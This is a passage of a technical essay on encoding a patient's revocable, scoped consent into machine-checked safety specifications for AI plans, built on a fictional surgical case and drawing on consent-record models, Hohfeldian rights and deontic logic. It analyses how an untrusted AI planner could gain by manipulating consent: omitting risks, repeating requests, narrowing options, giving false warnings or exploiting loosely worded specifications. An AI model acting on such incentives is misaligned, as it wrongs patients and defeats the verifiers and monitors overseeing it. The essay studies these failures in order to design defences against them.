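# Writing revocable, limited consent into machine-checked specifications for AI plans

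## Why a rule against crossing boundaries needs an exception for consent

Some AI safety proposals would let an AI system act only on plans that a computer has checked against written safety rules. One candidate rule forbids the system from crossing people's boundaries, for instance by cutting their skin, entering their homes or reading their private files. But people sometimes want these boundaries crossed, and a rule that has no exception for consent would deny them help they have asked for. In a dialogue with Chris Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), David Dalrymple (davidad) gave the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut through the skin to remove a cancerous tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon, and without a recognised procedure for consent, neither the patient nor the surgeon could do anything about it.

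The technical idea of a boundary comes largely from Andrew Critch, who uses the term for an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reproduces Critch's examples, which include a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and the firewall around a computer network. Here, a boundary is the limit around a person's body, property and private information that others may not cross by default, and a crossing is an action that affects what lies inside it.

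Boundaries attracted davidad because they promised a safety rule much simpler than a full account of human values. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie (2023) report his analogy that someone who understands nothing about music can still protect your ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The analogy fails for surgery, because measuring the skin cannot show whether the patient agreed to the cut. In a remark quoted in Lakin's compilation, davidad acknowledges that his design could probably not be used to stop people dying of cancer, since cancer takes place inside the boundary and treating it would conflict with preserving that boundary. He expected the design to work against violence and pandemics.

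### The design behind the rule

The rule was part of a larger scheme that davidad set out in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). People, with AI assistance, would write a world model, a mathematical description of how the world responds to what the system does. They would also write a specification, the formal statement of what a plan must and must not do. An AI planner would then search for plans. Nobody would have to trust the planner, however capable it was, because a plan could leave the computer only with a proof that it met the specification.

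A plan here is a rule that specifies what the system does in each situation it may meet, so a surgical plan covers both a patient who flinches and one who lies still. Each possible course of events under the plan is a trace, and most plans have a great many. The verifier is the trusted program that checks, before execution, that every trace meets the specification. It can be quite small, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which covers a family of such designs, puts the checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. The verifier's guarantee holds only relative to the world model, which may be wrong, so the system also needs a monitor, a trusted program that checks each action during execution and can block it.

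In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), davidad explains that the specification covers whole traces, not just end states, because otherwise the ends might always justify the means. For example, an arm that has healed after surgery looks the same whether or not the patient consented, so a rule about outcomes alone would treat the two operations alike. The same post restricts the system to bounded tasks over a finite period and lists respect for people's natural boundaries among the criteria that a plan must provably meet.

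davidad proposed bargaining to decide whose rules go into the specification. Stakeholders would submit their own models and specifications, and an algorithm would look for a fair compromise. The baseline would be what happens if one randomly chosen stakeholder dictates the result. A commenter on the 2023 post objected that this baseline gives leverage to anyone who would use a turn as dictator to hurt others. With any baseline, bargaining settles what a group will accept, but whether a blade may enter a person's arm is for that person to decide, whatever others agree to.

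The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, took up these ideas in Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme with davidad as its first director. The programme began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027, but its direction has changed a good deal. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said he had stopped the part meant to develop specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The £18m set aside for that work went into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems (software that controls physical processes) and turned to cybersecurity.

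By autumn 2026 the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, listed eight funded cybersecurity projects. Nora Ammann had become director and davidad technical advisor. A funding call for further teams, at £2.5m to £3.5m each, had a cut-off at the end of October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised programme thesis, still lists medical-device controllers and robots in human environments as possible applications. But it considers it less likely than before that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". So the surgical case is further from a practical trial than it looked in 2024. The case also matters more because, according to the thesis, trust concentrates in the specification and its assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. People still have to read and judge these, since a proof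 that a plan satisfies an exception can be valid even if the exception is badly written.

### Ana's case

Ana has a tumour under the skin of her left forearm. She is awake under local anaesthetic, and she lets a surgical system, R, cut the skin of that forearm to remove this one tumour, once, between 09:00 and 11:00. She may withdraw her consent at any moment. A withdrawal takes up to 2 seconds to reach R, and closing the wound takes up to 6 minutes. The case and its numbers are fictional. The exact values don't matter, except that neither delay is zero.

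Suppose that the specification contains only the plain rule: in every trace, R never crosses Ana's boundary. Write π for a plan, Tr(π) for the set of its traces, τ for a single trace and t for a moment in it. The rule is then

∀τ ∈ Tr(π), ∀t: ¬cross(R, Ana, τ, t)

where cross(R, Ana, τ, t) means that R crosses Ana's boundary at moment t of trace τ.

A plan treats Ana, in a weak sense, if R removes her tumour in at least one trace. The tumour lies under the skin, so at some point in that trace R's blade goes through the skin and breaks the rule. Because the rule has to hold in every trace, the verifier rejects every plan that treats Ana, however careful. It accepts a plan under which R does nothing all morning.

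Dalrymple and colleagues also allow guarantees that only limit the probability of a violation, but this does not help. R cannot treat Ana without crossing her boundary, so a crossing is at least as likely as treatment. If the limit is one in a million, a plan passes only if Ana's chance of having her tumour removed is at most one in a million.

The plain rule restrains only R, so a human surgeon could still operate. The protector in davidad's example also stops other people from crossing boundaries, so nobody can treat the patient.

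Replacing the rule against crossing boundaries with a rule against harm would avoid mentioning consent, but it would not protect autonomy. One form of specification Ammann suggests is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Removing Ana's tumour might well pass such a test, but so might removing it from a patient who had refused. In the dialogue with Lakin, davidad says he wants boundaries to formalise injunctions against disrespecting autonomy as well as against doing harm, and he deliberately treats the two as separate.

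Another repair would redefine the boundary so that welcome intrusions do not count as crossings. This fits poorly with davidad's account in a comment on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*. He says an action pierces a boundary when it makes an abstract model of the person less predictive, because influence reaches the inside by a route the model leaves out. Ordinary speech does not pierce the boundary, because it reaches a person through the senses, which the model includes. A scalpel presumably does, even when the patient agrees to the surgery, because agreement does not change the scalpel's route.

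A critic in the same discussion thought this threatened the whole framework. The critic argued that if the membrane is broad enough to keep a person safe, people will have to pierce each other's membranes all the time, and the theory will reduce to one of implied consent, in which the membrane adds nothing. That seems right about a definition that includes consent without stating it. The objection is weaker if the definition stays causal and consent gets its own clause, which people can read and audit separately.

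In a similar exchange below Lakin's compilation, one commenter used surgery as a counterexample to any simple rule against intrusion. The reply was that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, though consent does not always cancel a violation. That answer may be enough between people, but a verifier needs a specification of which acts count as consent and which violations they cancel.

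### Consent as the use of a power

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) worked out a vocabulary for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines his terms. A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. A has a liberty to do something (the encyclopedia uses the word "privilege") if and only if A has no duty not to do it. A has a power if and only if A can change her own or another's position in this scheme, for example by ending or creating a duty.

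Claims and duties come in pairs. Course notes from Pomona College quote Hohfeld's own illustration, from 1913: if X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty towards X to stay off, and the two statements are equivalent. In the same way Ana starts with a claim that R not cut her, and R has a duty to her not to. (Whether a machine can really owe anyone a duty makes no difference here. For the verifier, the duty means that any plan containing the cut fails.)

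When Ana consents, she uses a power to give up her claim for one stated case. In that case, R's duty disappears and R gains a liberty to make the cut. The encyclopedia gives the example of a neighbour who invites you in and so waives the claim that you stay off the property. In a waiver, a person lifts the rule that protects their boundary, but only for a stated case. To represent a waiver, a computer needs a consent record, a data structure that specifies who permits whom to do what and under which conditions.

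The plain rule specifies what R may do but provides no way for anyone to change those permissions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called rules about conduct primary rules, and rules about how people may introduce or change them secondary rules. An exception for consent needs a secondary rule from which the verifier can determine whose act changes R's duties, and how far.

The vocabulary also guards against some easy mistakes. A liberty to cut is not a duty to cut, so R may stop at any point without wronging Ana, at least as far as the waiver goes. Nor is it a claim against her. Had Ana promised to go through with the operation, the promise would have given someone a claim that she do so. The reply below Lakin's compilation goes on to wonder whether taking back a promise, on terms outside the original agreement, amounts to stealing from the person who relied on it. Whatever one thinks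 of that, a bare waiver promises nothing, and Ana can take it back without owing R an excuse. (Hohfeld's liberty is also no more than the absence of a duty, which logicians distinguish from a permission that someone has explicitly granted.)

R owes the duty to Ana, which limits who can release R from it. A licence to perform surgery gives its holder a liberty to practise, but the body that issues it cannot give up Ana's claim over her own arm. Neither can the hospital or, most importantly, the planner. In Hohfeld's terms, Ana has an immunity against all three because they lack the power to alter her claim. If the planner could write the consent that its own plan needs, it could exempt any of its plans from the rule.

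### Four demands on the exception

Switching the rule off for Ana between 09:00 and 11:00 would let R operate, but it would also let R cut her right arm or read her messages. A usable exception has to meet four requirements.

The first is limited scope. The scope of a permission is the set of actions it covers. Ana agreed to the removal of one tumour, so the exception must not cover removing a second lump that R exposes while the wound is open, even though removing it may be good medicine.

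Consent needs a separate time limit. A cut at 11:01 is a crossing that Ana did not agree to, even if the work started late and R could have made a cut in the same place and for the same purpose at 10:30.

Withdrawal must also be effective. Once Ana's withdrawal reaches R, R must lose its permission to continue the operation, whatever steps remain in the plan. Deleting a record is not enough, because R may make another cut during the 2 seconds before the message arrives, and if R freezes when it does, Ana is left with an open wound that needed up to 6 minutes' more work. The world model must also allow for Ana changing her mind. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as nondeterministic, which means the verifier checks the specification against every behaviour in a specified set without estimating how likely each one is. For Ana, that set should include withdrawing at any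 moment of the operation, even if patients rarely do.

Finally, the exception must not widen unnoticed. Widening is any change after which a specification allows an action that it did not allow before, and it can happen without anyone editing the consent clause. In davidad's architecture, people keep revising the world model, and the specification uses the model's concepts. Kolly and Segerie note that rules written earlier may need updating when new concepts are added. If a revision expands "left forearm" to include the wrist, R gains a permission that Ana never gave, even though the wording of her consent hasn't changed. A capable planner makes such slips more dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a definition which matches people's judgement in normal situations can stop matching it once a system optimises against the definition, so the planner's search may turn up the very plan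 that exploits the loose wording.

In 2024 nobody had worked out the mathematics for an exception of this kind. The dialogue with Lakin uses "boundary protocols" for the procedures that would let people cooperate across boundaries, including in surgery, and davidad credits the full vision of them to Critch. He thought such protocols, if they worked out, would be strictly superior to his own plan for boundaries. Critch had already supplied the mathematics of boundaries themselves, but davidad said he did not currently see how to fill in the mathematical details of the protocols. He hoped Critch, perhaps with help from others at a forthcoming workshop, could write down some indications of how to formalise them.

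## What a consent record must contain and who can create one

A verifier can apply an exception for consent only if it can look up what the person agreed to. The most detailed formal model of such a record comes from research on multi-agent systems, where people and programs act in a shared environment under shared rules. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) defines consent as an action that removes the normative consequences of infringing a norm that protects someone's sovereignty, provided the infringement has a purpose and keeps to certain conditions. Sovereignty covers a person's body, goods and knowledge, so it functions much like a boundary.

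### The parts of the record

The model describes the world at any moment by a set of facts, each true or false. An action is a pair ⟨p, r⟩, where p is what the action makes true and r is the resource it uses or affects. By default, nobody may act on a resource that belongs to someone else. A consent record then has five parts:

⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩

G is the giver, R is the receiver (in Ana's case, the surgical system), N is the set of norms they have agreed on, g is the receiver's stated goal, and t is the action that needs consent.

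N normally contains at least one authorisation and one commitment. The authorisation ⟨G, R, c, ⟨p, r⟩⟩ lets R perform the action while the condition c holds, and c has a fixed form:

c = c_det ∧ ¬c_exp

The permission starts to apply when the detachment condition c_det becomes true and ends when the expiration condition c_exp becomes true, so R may act only while c_det is true and c_exp is false. The commitment ⟨R, G, p, g⟩ binds R to bring about the stated goal g once p is true. This goes further than a bare waiver, which leaves R free to stop at any time. The parties can add other norms, such as a ban on using the resource for a different purpose. Someone who gives consent without being asked can leave out the commitment.

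This structure is based on some philosophical requirements. Consent requires an observable act, so a traveller who has only mentally abandoned a suitcase at an airport has not yet consented to anyone taking it. Each consent is specific to an agent, action, goal and set of norms, and changing any of these creates a new consent. The permitted action must be possible. Consent lasts until something ends it, so a parent who lends a child the car does not withdraw consent by falling asleep.

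A record begins in the state Negotiating. It becomes Active if the parties agree on the norms and Deferred if they don't. An Active record ends as Unrealised if it expires before R has acted, Honoured if R fulfils every norm, Violated if R breaks at least one, or Renegotiate if a party withdraws.

### A photo and a forearm

Apeiron and colleagues apply the model to Case 122 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature proposed names for the faces in users' photos, and it allegedly stored biometric data without the consent that Illinois law requires. The model gives the user U sovereignty over a photo and an account. Default prohibitions bar Facebook, F, from scanning the photo, storing biometric data from it or deleting the account. The user then grants one authorisation:

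⟨U, F, uploadedPhoto ∧ ¬deletedAccount, ⟨scannedPhoto, photo⟩⟩

Facebook may scan the photo once the user has uploaded it, for as long as the account exists, and it commits to suggesting a tag after the scan. The agreement does not lift the prohibition on storing biometric data. Storing the data is therefore a violation even though Facebook had permission to scan the same photo, because an authorisation covers a particular action on a resource, not every use of that resource. In a variant, Facebook asks to suggest tags and collect biometric data, and the user agrees only to the tags. If Facebook accepts this, the agreed goal becomes suggesting a tag without collecting biometric data. If it refuses, the record ends as Deferred and Facebook may not scan at all.

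The result depends on someone having listed scanning and storing as separate actions. If the list had combined them into one action, the user could not have agreed to one without the other.

Ana's record takes the same form:

⟨Ana, R, {AU, CO}, tumourRemoved, ⟨skinCut, leftForearm⟩⟩

AU = ⟨Ana, R, from0900 ∧ ¬from1100, ⟨skinCut, leftForearm⟩⟩

CO = ⟨R, Ana, skinCut, tumourRemoved⟩

Here from0900 becomes true at 09:00 and stays true, and from1100 does the same at 11:00. The prohibitions on cutting Ana's right arm and reading her messages remain in force. The record does not yet commit R to closing the wound, so it needs a second commitment, ⟨R, Ana, skinCut, woundClosed⟩. It also does not yet express "once". Actions in this model only make facts true, and skinCut is already true after the first cut, so a second cut does not change the described state.

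### Running Ana's record through the algorithms

Apeiron and colleagues also give algorithms for requesting consent and updating its state. The updating algorithm checks each active record for four conditions in this order, stopping at the first that holds: the authorisation expired before R acted, R has violated a norm, R has satisfied every norm, or someone has withdrawn.

Suppose R makes its first cut at 09:30 and the algorithm runs a minute later. The model counts a commitment as violated whenever its trigger is true and its goal is false. The skin has been cut but the tumour is still in place, so the record ends as Violated. Almost any operation would fail in this way because removing a tumour takes time, so the commitment needs a deadline. With photo tags, the gap between the scan and the suggestion may be too short to matter.

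If Ana withdraws at 09:31, the outcome is worse. The algorithm finds a violation before it checks for withdrawal, so it records R as at fault for not removing a tumour that Ana had just told R to leave in place.

The opposite mistake is possible too. Suppose Ana withdraws before the first cut, but R completes the whole operation before the algorithm next runs. The withdrawal is not part of the condition c, so R has not violated the authorisation, and it has kept both commitments. The record ends as Honoured, although Ana had refused the operation by the time it began. Testing for withdrawal first would correct the label, but R would still have had a valid authorisation when it cut. It seems better to put the withdrawal into the expiration condition itself:

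c_exp = from1100 ∨ withdrawn

A cut after Ana's withdrawal is then a violation, whenever the algorithm happens to run.

Apeiron and colleagues let either Facebook or the user revoke the consent, because both must agree for as long as it lasts. This symmetry is odd for a waiver, because R is already free not to cut. A power to revoke would only let R escape its commitments, including the commitment to close a wound it has already opened. Ana should be able to end the permission without R's agreement, and if R can also end it, the duties that the first cut triggered should survive.

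Two smaller gaps would matter in a trusted program. The function that checks whether R already has consent looks for an authorisation among the norms in force but, as described, does not test whether the authorisation's condition holds at that moment, so at 08:00 it would report that R has Ana's consent. The definition also puts the giver of consent first, while the algorithms for requesting and monitoring consent put the receiver first. A program that read the record by position could therefore mistake R for the patient, which named fields would prevent.

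One of the paper's nine use cases gets the expiration condition wrong. A user whose account has been hacked tells Facebook that it may delete the account. The permission should last until the account is gone, so the expiration condition should be deletedAccount. The paper instead sets both the whole condition, c, and the expiration condition, c_exp, to ¬deletedAccount. This contradicts the definition, under which c must be false whenever c_exp is true. Taken literally, the permission has already expired while the account exists. The updating algorithm would close the record as Unrealised the first time it ran, and deleting the account as the user had asked would count as a violation. A later use case correctly uses deletedAccount as the expiration condition, so this is surely a slip, and the paper's argument does not depend on it.

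In that example the extra negation takes a permission away. In Ana's record it would grant one. With ¬from1100 as the expiration condition, the authorisation's condition becomes

c = from0900 ∧ ¬¬from1100 = from1100

Under this condition, R may not cut before 11:00 but may cut indefinitely from then on. A verifier that evaluated only the condition would reject a cut at 10:00 and accept one at midnight, and its proof would be valid. The updating algorithm would close the same record as Unrealised, so two trusted components would give conflicting results about what Ana had allowed. Evaluating the condition at 08:59, 10:00 and 11:01 before Ana signs would catch the error. The answers should be no, yes and no, but the faulty version gives no, no and yes.

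So far the model rests mainly on worked examples. Apeiron and colleagues name the lack of user studies and of integration into a real multi-agent system as its main limitations. In a doctoral paper from the same year, *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, Apeiron (2025) lists three topics for future work: how the model compares with people's intuitions about consent, consent among several parties, and who is culpable for a violation. A master's thesis at Utrecht, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, put the model into simulations of agents that share resources. It used three agent personas, varied how sensitive the agents were to consent, and examined whether large language models could reason with the model. Such simulations can show how the rules play out in a population of agents, but a user study is needed to test whether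 the rules match what a patient means by "yes".

Model checking, in which a program explores every state that a system can reach, can find faults in a life cycle before anyone relies on it. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) model-checked a consent protocol between software agents that accept each other's terms of service. The protocol also has seven states, though different ones. All nine properties held in a search that covered up to three new versions of the terms, two changes to the accepting agent and four logged decisions for each round of consent. The properties still need careful wording. One requires only that an acceptance exist somewhere in the chain of records before an agent may use a service. Because records are never deleted, an old acceptance would still satisfy that property after a later refusal, and other parts of the protocol have to catch the refusal.

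Each of Kadaboina's records includes a digital fingerprint of the exact terms and another of the agent's configuration, and the parties can require new consent when either changes. Ana's record lacks these. It should likewise identify the explanation she received and the version of R's software, because if the hospital updates R overnight, the system operating on her will not be quite the one she agreed to.

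### What only an attestation can supply

Even a flawless record shows only that somebody performed an act of consent. Kadaboina earlier built a system for a consumer technology company that linked every acceptance to the exact version of the terms. It proved who had accepted what and when, but users spent a median of under four seconds on the acceptance screen.

In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) traces this style of consent to the doctrine of notice and choice, which Alan Westin established in 1967. Under this doctrine, an organisation discloses what it will do with people's information and asks them to agree. People accept whatever terms they get because the terms are complicated and not negotiable.

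Singh proposes nine criteria for valid consent. The act must be observable and uncoerced, and the person's beliefs must be true and complete. The person must be mentally fit, intend to consent and be paying attention. She must also meet any statutory conditions, such as a minimum age, and must not be under the other party's power or have been misled by them. A program can check that Ana pressed a button and, with a trusted registry, that she is old enough. The other criteria concern her state of mind or her dealings with R and the hospital.

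Better sensors would not fully solve this problem. Ana might press the button at 08:50 after a full and accurate explanation, or she might press it at the same moment after someone has told her, falsely, that she will lose the arm if she waits. The two records would be identical. A checker whose only input is the record must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. More inputs would help somewhat. The system could ask Ana which arm R will cut and what scar to expect, and wrong answers would be good grounds for stopping. Right answers would be weaker evidence for going ahead, because she could repeat the facts and still be acting under pressure.

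At some point the specification has to accept somebody's word. An attestation is a signed statement that a responsible person has assessed these matters:

attest(clinician, informed(Ana) ∧ competent(Ana) ∧ uncoerced(Ana))

The verifier can check the signature and make the attestation a condition of the permission, but it cannot check whether the clinician's statement is true. It therefore proves that if the statement is true and the world model is accurate, R crosses Ana's boundary only as she validly allowed. The attestation should also have a time limit, because competence can lapse. Ana may be clear-headed at 08:50 and confused at 10:15, after an unplanned sedative.

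A mathematical treatment of consent runs into the same limit. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, starts from the principle that nobody should be bound by a commitment they did not authorise, with each person's standing weighted by their stake. A decision d counts as authorised if

Σ sᵢ(d) · 1[Consentᵢ(d)] ≥ θ · Σ sᵢ(d)

where sᵢ(d) is person i's stake, the indicator 1[…] equals 1 if that person consents and 0 otherwise, and θ is the required share. The axiom itself sets θ to 1, which gives everyone with a stake a veto. If Ana is the only person with a stake in her forearm, the formula reduces to whether her indicator equals 1. Farzulla acknowledges that the indicator can encode a verified act but cannot separate enthusiasm from reluctance, or from consent given because every option was unacceptable. Nor does the framework give a full account of coercion or competence. It does offer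 a rule for missing information, which is that an unknown answer from someone with a stake rules out a verified yes. For R, an absent attestation should count in the same way, however likely it is that Ana was well informed.

Philosophers disagree about whether the recorded act is the consent itself or only evidence of it. Healey (2022) describes both views in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*. Heidi Hurd and Kimberly Ferzan hold that consent is a mental state, because autonomy lies in the will and a person can choose without expressing the choice. Their opponents hold that consent requires some form of communication. If Hurd and Ferzan are right, Ana's record can be authentic and still be wrong about whether she consented.

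Healey reports Renée Bolinger's argument against the mental view of consent. She imagines a world without consent, in which operating on Arnold violates his rights unless he stably and autonomously desires the operation. Beth, the surgeon, can hear what he says but cannot see his desires, so if she is conscientious, she may refuse an operation that would do him good. Bolinger's solution is to let publicly recognised acts of communication create the permission, whatever the giver is privately thinking. Healey adds that both parties should be able to observe the act and should know that they both can.

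R is in Beth's position, so a specification has to use acts whichever camp is right. The drawback is that a record of acts protects R from blame better than it protects Ana from being wronged. Singh takes the distinction between wrongdoing and culpability from the legal philosopher Larry Alexander. Someone does wrong by acting without the other person's real consent, and is culpable by acting without believing that the consent exists. If Ana confirms the wrong screen by accident, R may be blameless, but it has still cut her against her will. This is a reason to require more than convention does, such as a second confirmation after a short pause.

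### Why a planner has reason to seek consent

Under the plain rule, the planner had nothing to gain from Ana's consent. With the exception for consent, a planner rewarded for removing tumours can get more reward by obtaining her consent, because it lets the planner's plans pass.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a precise account of this kind of incentive. They draw a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which, with special nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if changing X alone, to the value it would have had under some other decision, would change the utility that the agent expects from its best policy. A graph with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility.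 In Ana's case the path is short:

what R tells Ana → whether Ana consents → whether R removes the tumour

Suppose every operation with consent succeeds, and the planner gets a reward of 1 if R removes the tumour and 0 otherwise. Ana agrees with probability 0.7 after a full explanation and 0.9 after one that leaves out the scar. The planner's best policy is to leave out the scar, which gives an expected reward of 0.9. If the planner still left out the scar but Ana decided as she would have after the full explanation, the expected reward would be 0.7. The planner therefore gains 0.2 by shaping her decision. Neither policy moves the blade without a consent record, so a specification that checks only for a record allows both.

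The theorem shows where an incentive is possible, but whether one exists depends on the numbers. If Ana would give the same answer whatever R told her, the planner would gain nothing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that a system with an incentive need not act on it. A weak planner might never discover that the scar matters, but this is little reassurance when the planner may be very capable.

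The planner can also gain without omitting anything. In the algorithms of Apeiron and colleagues, a refusal adds nothing to the norms in force, so the procedure issues another request the next time R seeks to cut. If Ana had an independent 0.3 chance of agreeing each time, five requests would produce at least one yes with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. The procedure also lets an agent state a goal that differs from its real one. This is useful for modelling insincere agents, but it means the recorded purpose is only what the receiver chose to declare.

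Or the planner could narrow the choice. Farzulla observes that someone who picks the less harmful of two imposed options authorises that choice but not the exclusion of other options. If R offers Ana only surgery this morning or no treatment, when waiting a month would be safe, her agreement to surgery is genuine, but R left out the option of waiting. The planner still has an incentive to influence her after she agrees, because it would lose its reward if she withdrew. A warning that stopping now would be dangerous could keep her from withdrawing even if it were false.

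### Keeping the planner out of the decision

One remedy is to let only authenticated events from outside the planner create a consent record. In the model of Apeiron and colleagues, by contrast, the receiver itself runs the consent-request procedure and then adds the result to the norms. In Kadaboina's protocol, the agent that accepts the terms writes its own record, including whether it understood each clause, and the other side cannot independently verify the fingerprint of the accepting agent's configuration. These arrangements may be good enough between agents that expect an audit, but not for an untrusted planner.

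*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that consent to highly sensitive decisions could require authentication instead of a yes/no prompt, or that hard-coded gates could guard certain actions while the rest of the agent's reasoning stays flexible. For Ana, the gate might be a small bedside device with a signing key that the planner cannot use. The device displays the terms in words that it generates from the formal record. When Ana confirms, it signs that exact record together with a single-use number, so that nobody can reuse her confirmation. The clinician signs the attestation separately. A trusted program activates the record only if both signatures are valid.

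The requirement on every trace is easy to state. Write ρ for a record, and let grant(Ana, ρ, τ, t) mean that the device signs Ana's agreement to ρ at moment t of trace τ:

∀τ ∈ Tr(π), ∀t: active(ρ, τ, t) → ∃t′ ≤ t: grant(Ana, ρ, τ, t′)

A record can be active only if Ana granted it earlier. If the planner has no access to the key, a verifier can establish this from the design of the device and the trusted program. This protects against forged and reused consent, but not against consent that the planner obtained without mentioning the scar, because Ana's signature is then genuine.

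So the specification would also have to bar plans from influencing Ana's decision through omissions, pressure or repeated requests. The facts about a plan should still influence her. A plan that needs a smaller incision, for example, ought to have a better chance of winning her agreement. Barring all influence would be far too strong, because Ana would then have to give the same answer whatever plan R proposed.

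Influence is also hard for a verifier to detect. The verifier checks whether each trace meets the specification on its own, but detecting influence requires comparing traces to see whether Ana would have decided differently after a different explanation. The treatment of human behaviour that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest makes this harder. If the world model lets Ana agree or refuse after anything R does, it contains no information about which words would sway her, though the planner may have learned this from earlier patients.

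Training could remove the incentive itself. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily do harm there. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action. If the default is to tell Ana everything, the planner's score uses the same 0.7 chance of consent whether or not it mentions the scar, so the 0.2 gain from leaving it out disappears. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method leaves no instrumental control incentive over the delicate part.

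They also acknowledge that an agent with no incentive to change someone's decision may still change it as a side effect. The method is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, and proving this is an open problem. They add that beyond a single time step, experiments cannot in general identify the causal effects that the method needs, so designers have to supply assumptions. In Ana's case, the method also depends on how the planner was trained, and the planner is the component that nobody is supposed to trust. The method could make manipulation less likely, but the verifier's guarantee should not depend on it.

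What the verifier can check is who communicates with Ana, and how. A clinician or a fixed text explains the operation, and the device makes the request once. If she refuses, the refusal goes on record and blocks further requests for the same operation that day. R may send Ana only messages from an approved set M:

∀τ ∈ Tr(π), ∀t, ∀m: tell(R, Ana, m, τ, t) → m ∈ M

M might include a request to keep the arm still, but no advice on whether to continue. This rule applies to each trace separately, so the verifier can check it. It also rules out much useful conversation. If Ana asks why R plans to cut along one line rather than another, R cannot answer, and the clinician may have to rely on R's own description of the plan.

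Some influence will remain even if R never speaks to Ana, because the planner still chooses which plan the clinician describes. If the fixed text mentions scars but not numbness, the planner has an incentive to choose a plan that leaves a smaller scar but a numb hand. Someone other than R has to compare the explanation with the plan before Ana hears it.

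## How deontic logic represents a permission that lifts a prohibition

Even if Ana's record is genuine and a clinician has attested to it, the specification still has to combine it with the rule that R must not cut her. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, is the obvious tool, but in its best-known system the rule and the permission contradict each other, and several alternatives let a broad permission be inferred from a narrow one.

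### A contradiction in standard deontic logic

Modern deontic logic began in 1951 with the work of the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the system that became the benchmark, known as standard deontic logic. It adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic: Op means that p is obligatory. Prohibition and permission then get definitions in terms of O:

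Fp = O¬p (p is forbidden)

Pp = ¬O¬p (p is permitted)

The system has two axioms for O, O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) and Op → ¬O¬p. The second rules out conflicting obligations. The system also has a rule that if p is a theorem, so is Op. Together these give a rule called RM, which makes whatever follows logically from an obligatory state of affairs obligatory too: if p → q is a theorem, so is Op → Oq.

Let *cut* mean that R cuts Ana's skin, and *agreedCut* that R makes the cut she agreed to. An agreed cut is a cut by definition, so ¬cut → ¬agreedCut is a theorem.

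1. O¬cut (the general prohibition)
2. O¬cut → O¬agreedCut (RM)
3. O¬agreedCut (from 1 and 2)
4. P agreedCut, which means ¬O¬agreedCut (Ana's consent)

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. If the verifier uses these lines as premises, it can prove that any plan is acceptable. If it instead requires every trace to satisfy them, it rejects any plan that has a trace, because no trace can satisfy both. Rejecting everything is the safer failure, but it leaves Ana's tumour untreated.

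The trouble comes from the definition of permission. If P means only that no prohibition exists, Ana's "yes" cannot lift a prohibition and can only be a false statement that there never was one.

Under this definition, it is also a theorem that everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional. The system therefore cannot represent a question that a body of rules has not settled, such as the encyclopedia's example of whether a website may store people's search data before any law deals with it. Suppose R's specification does not cover whether R may keep the removed tissue for research. Standard deontic logic would class keeping it as permitted, just as if Ana had agreed.

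### Weak and strong permission

In *Norm and Action* (1963), von Wright distinguished weak from strong permission. As Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues explain in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012), an action is weakly permitted if a code of norms does not forbid it, and strongly permitted if the code explicitly permits it.

Consent must be represented as a strong permission. A weak permission exists only where there is no prohibition, so it cannot serve as an exception to one. It can also arise from an oversight, without anyone acting. Ana's waiver, by contrast, exercises a Hohfeldian power, and the verifier must be able to trace R's permission to that act.

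Governatori and colleagues report that Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin saw only one prescriptive kind of permission, not two. On their view, "weak" and "strong" merely describe how a permission comes about within a system of norms. That seems right about R's position at 10:00, since R either may cut or may not. But the distinction is still useful here, because the verifier needs information about how the permission came about.

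### What follows from an explicit permission

If Ana lets R cut her forearm, she presumably also lets R touch it, although her record doesn't mention touching. So some permissions follow from explicit ones, and a specification has to settle which. In 2003 David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre offered definitions based on input/output logic, which writes a norm as a pair (a, x): if a is the case, x ought to be. Let G be the set of obligations, P the set of explicit permissions and out(G) the set of all pairs that follow from G. As Governatori and colleagues present them, the definitions are:

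- Negative permission: (a, ¬x) is not in out(G).
- Static positive permission: (a, x) is in out(G ∪ {(b, y)}) for some (b, y) in P.
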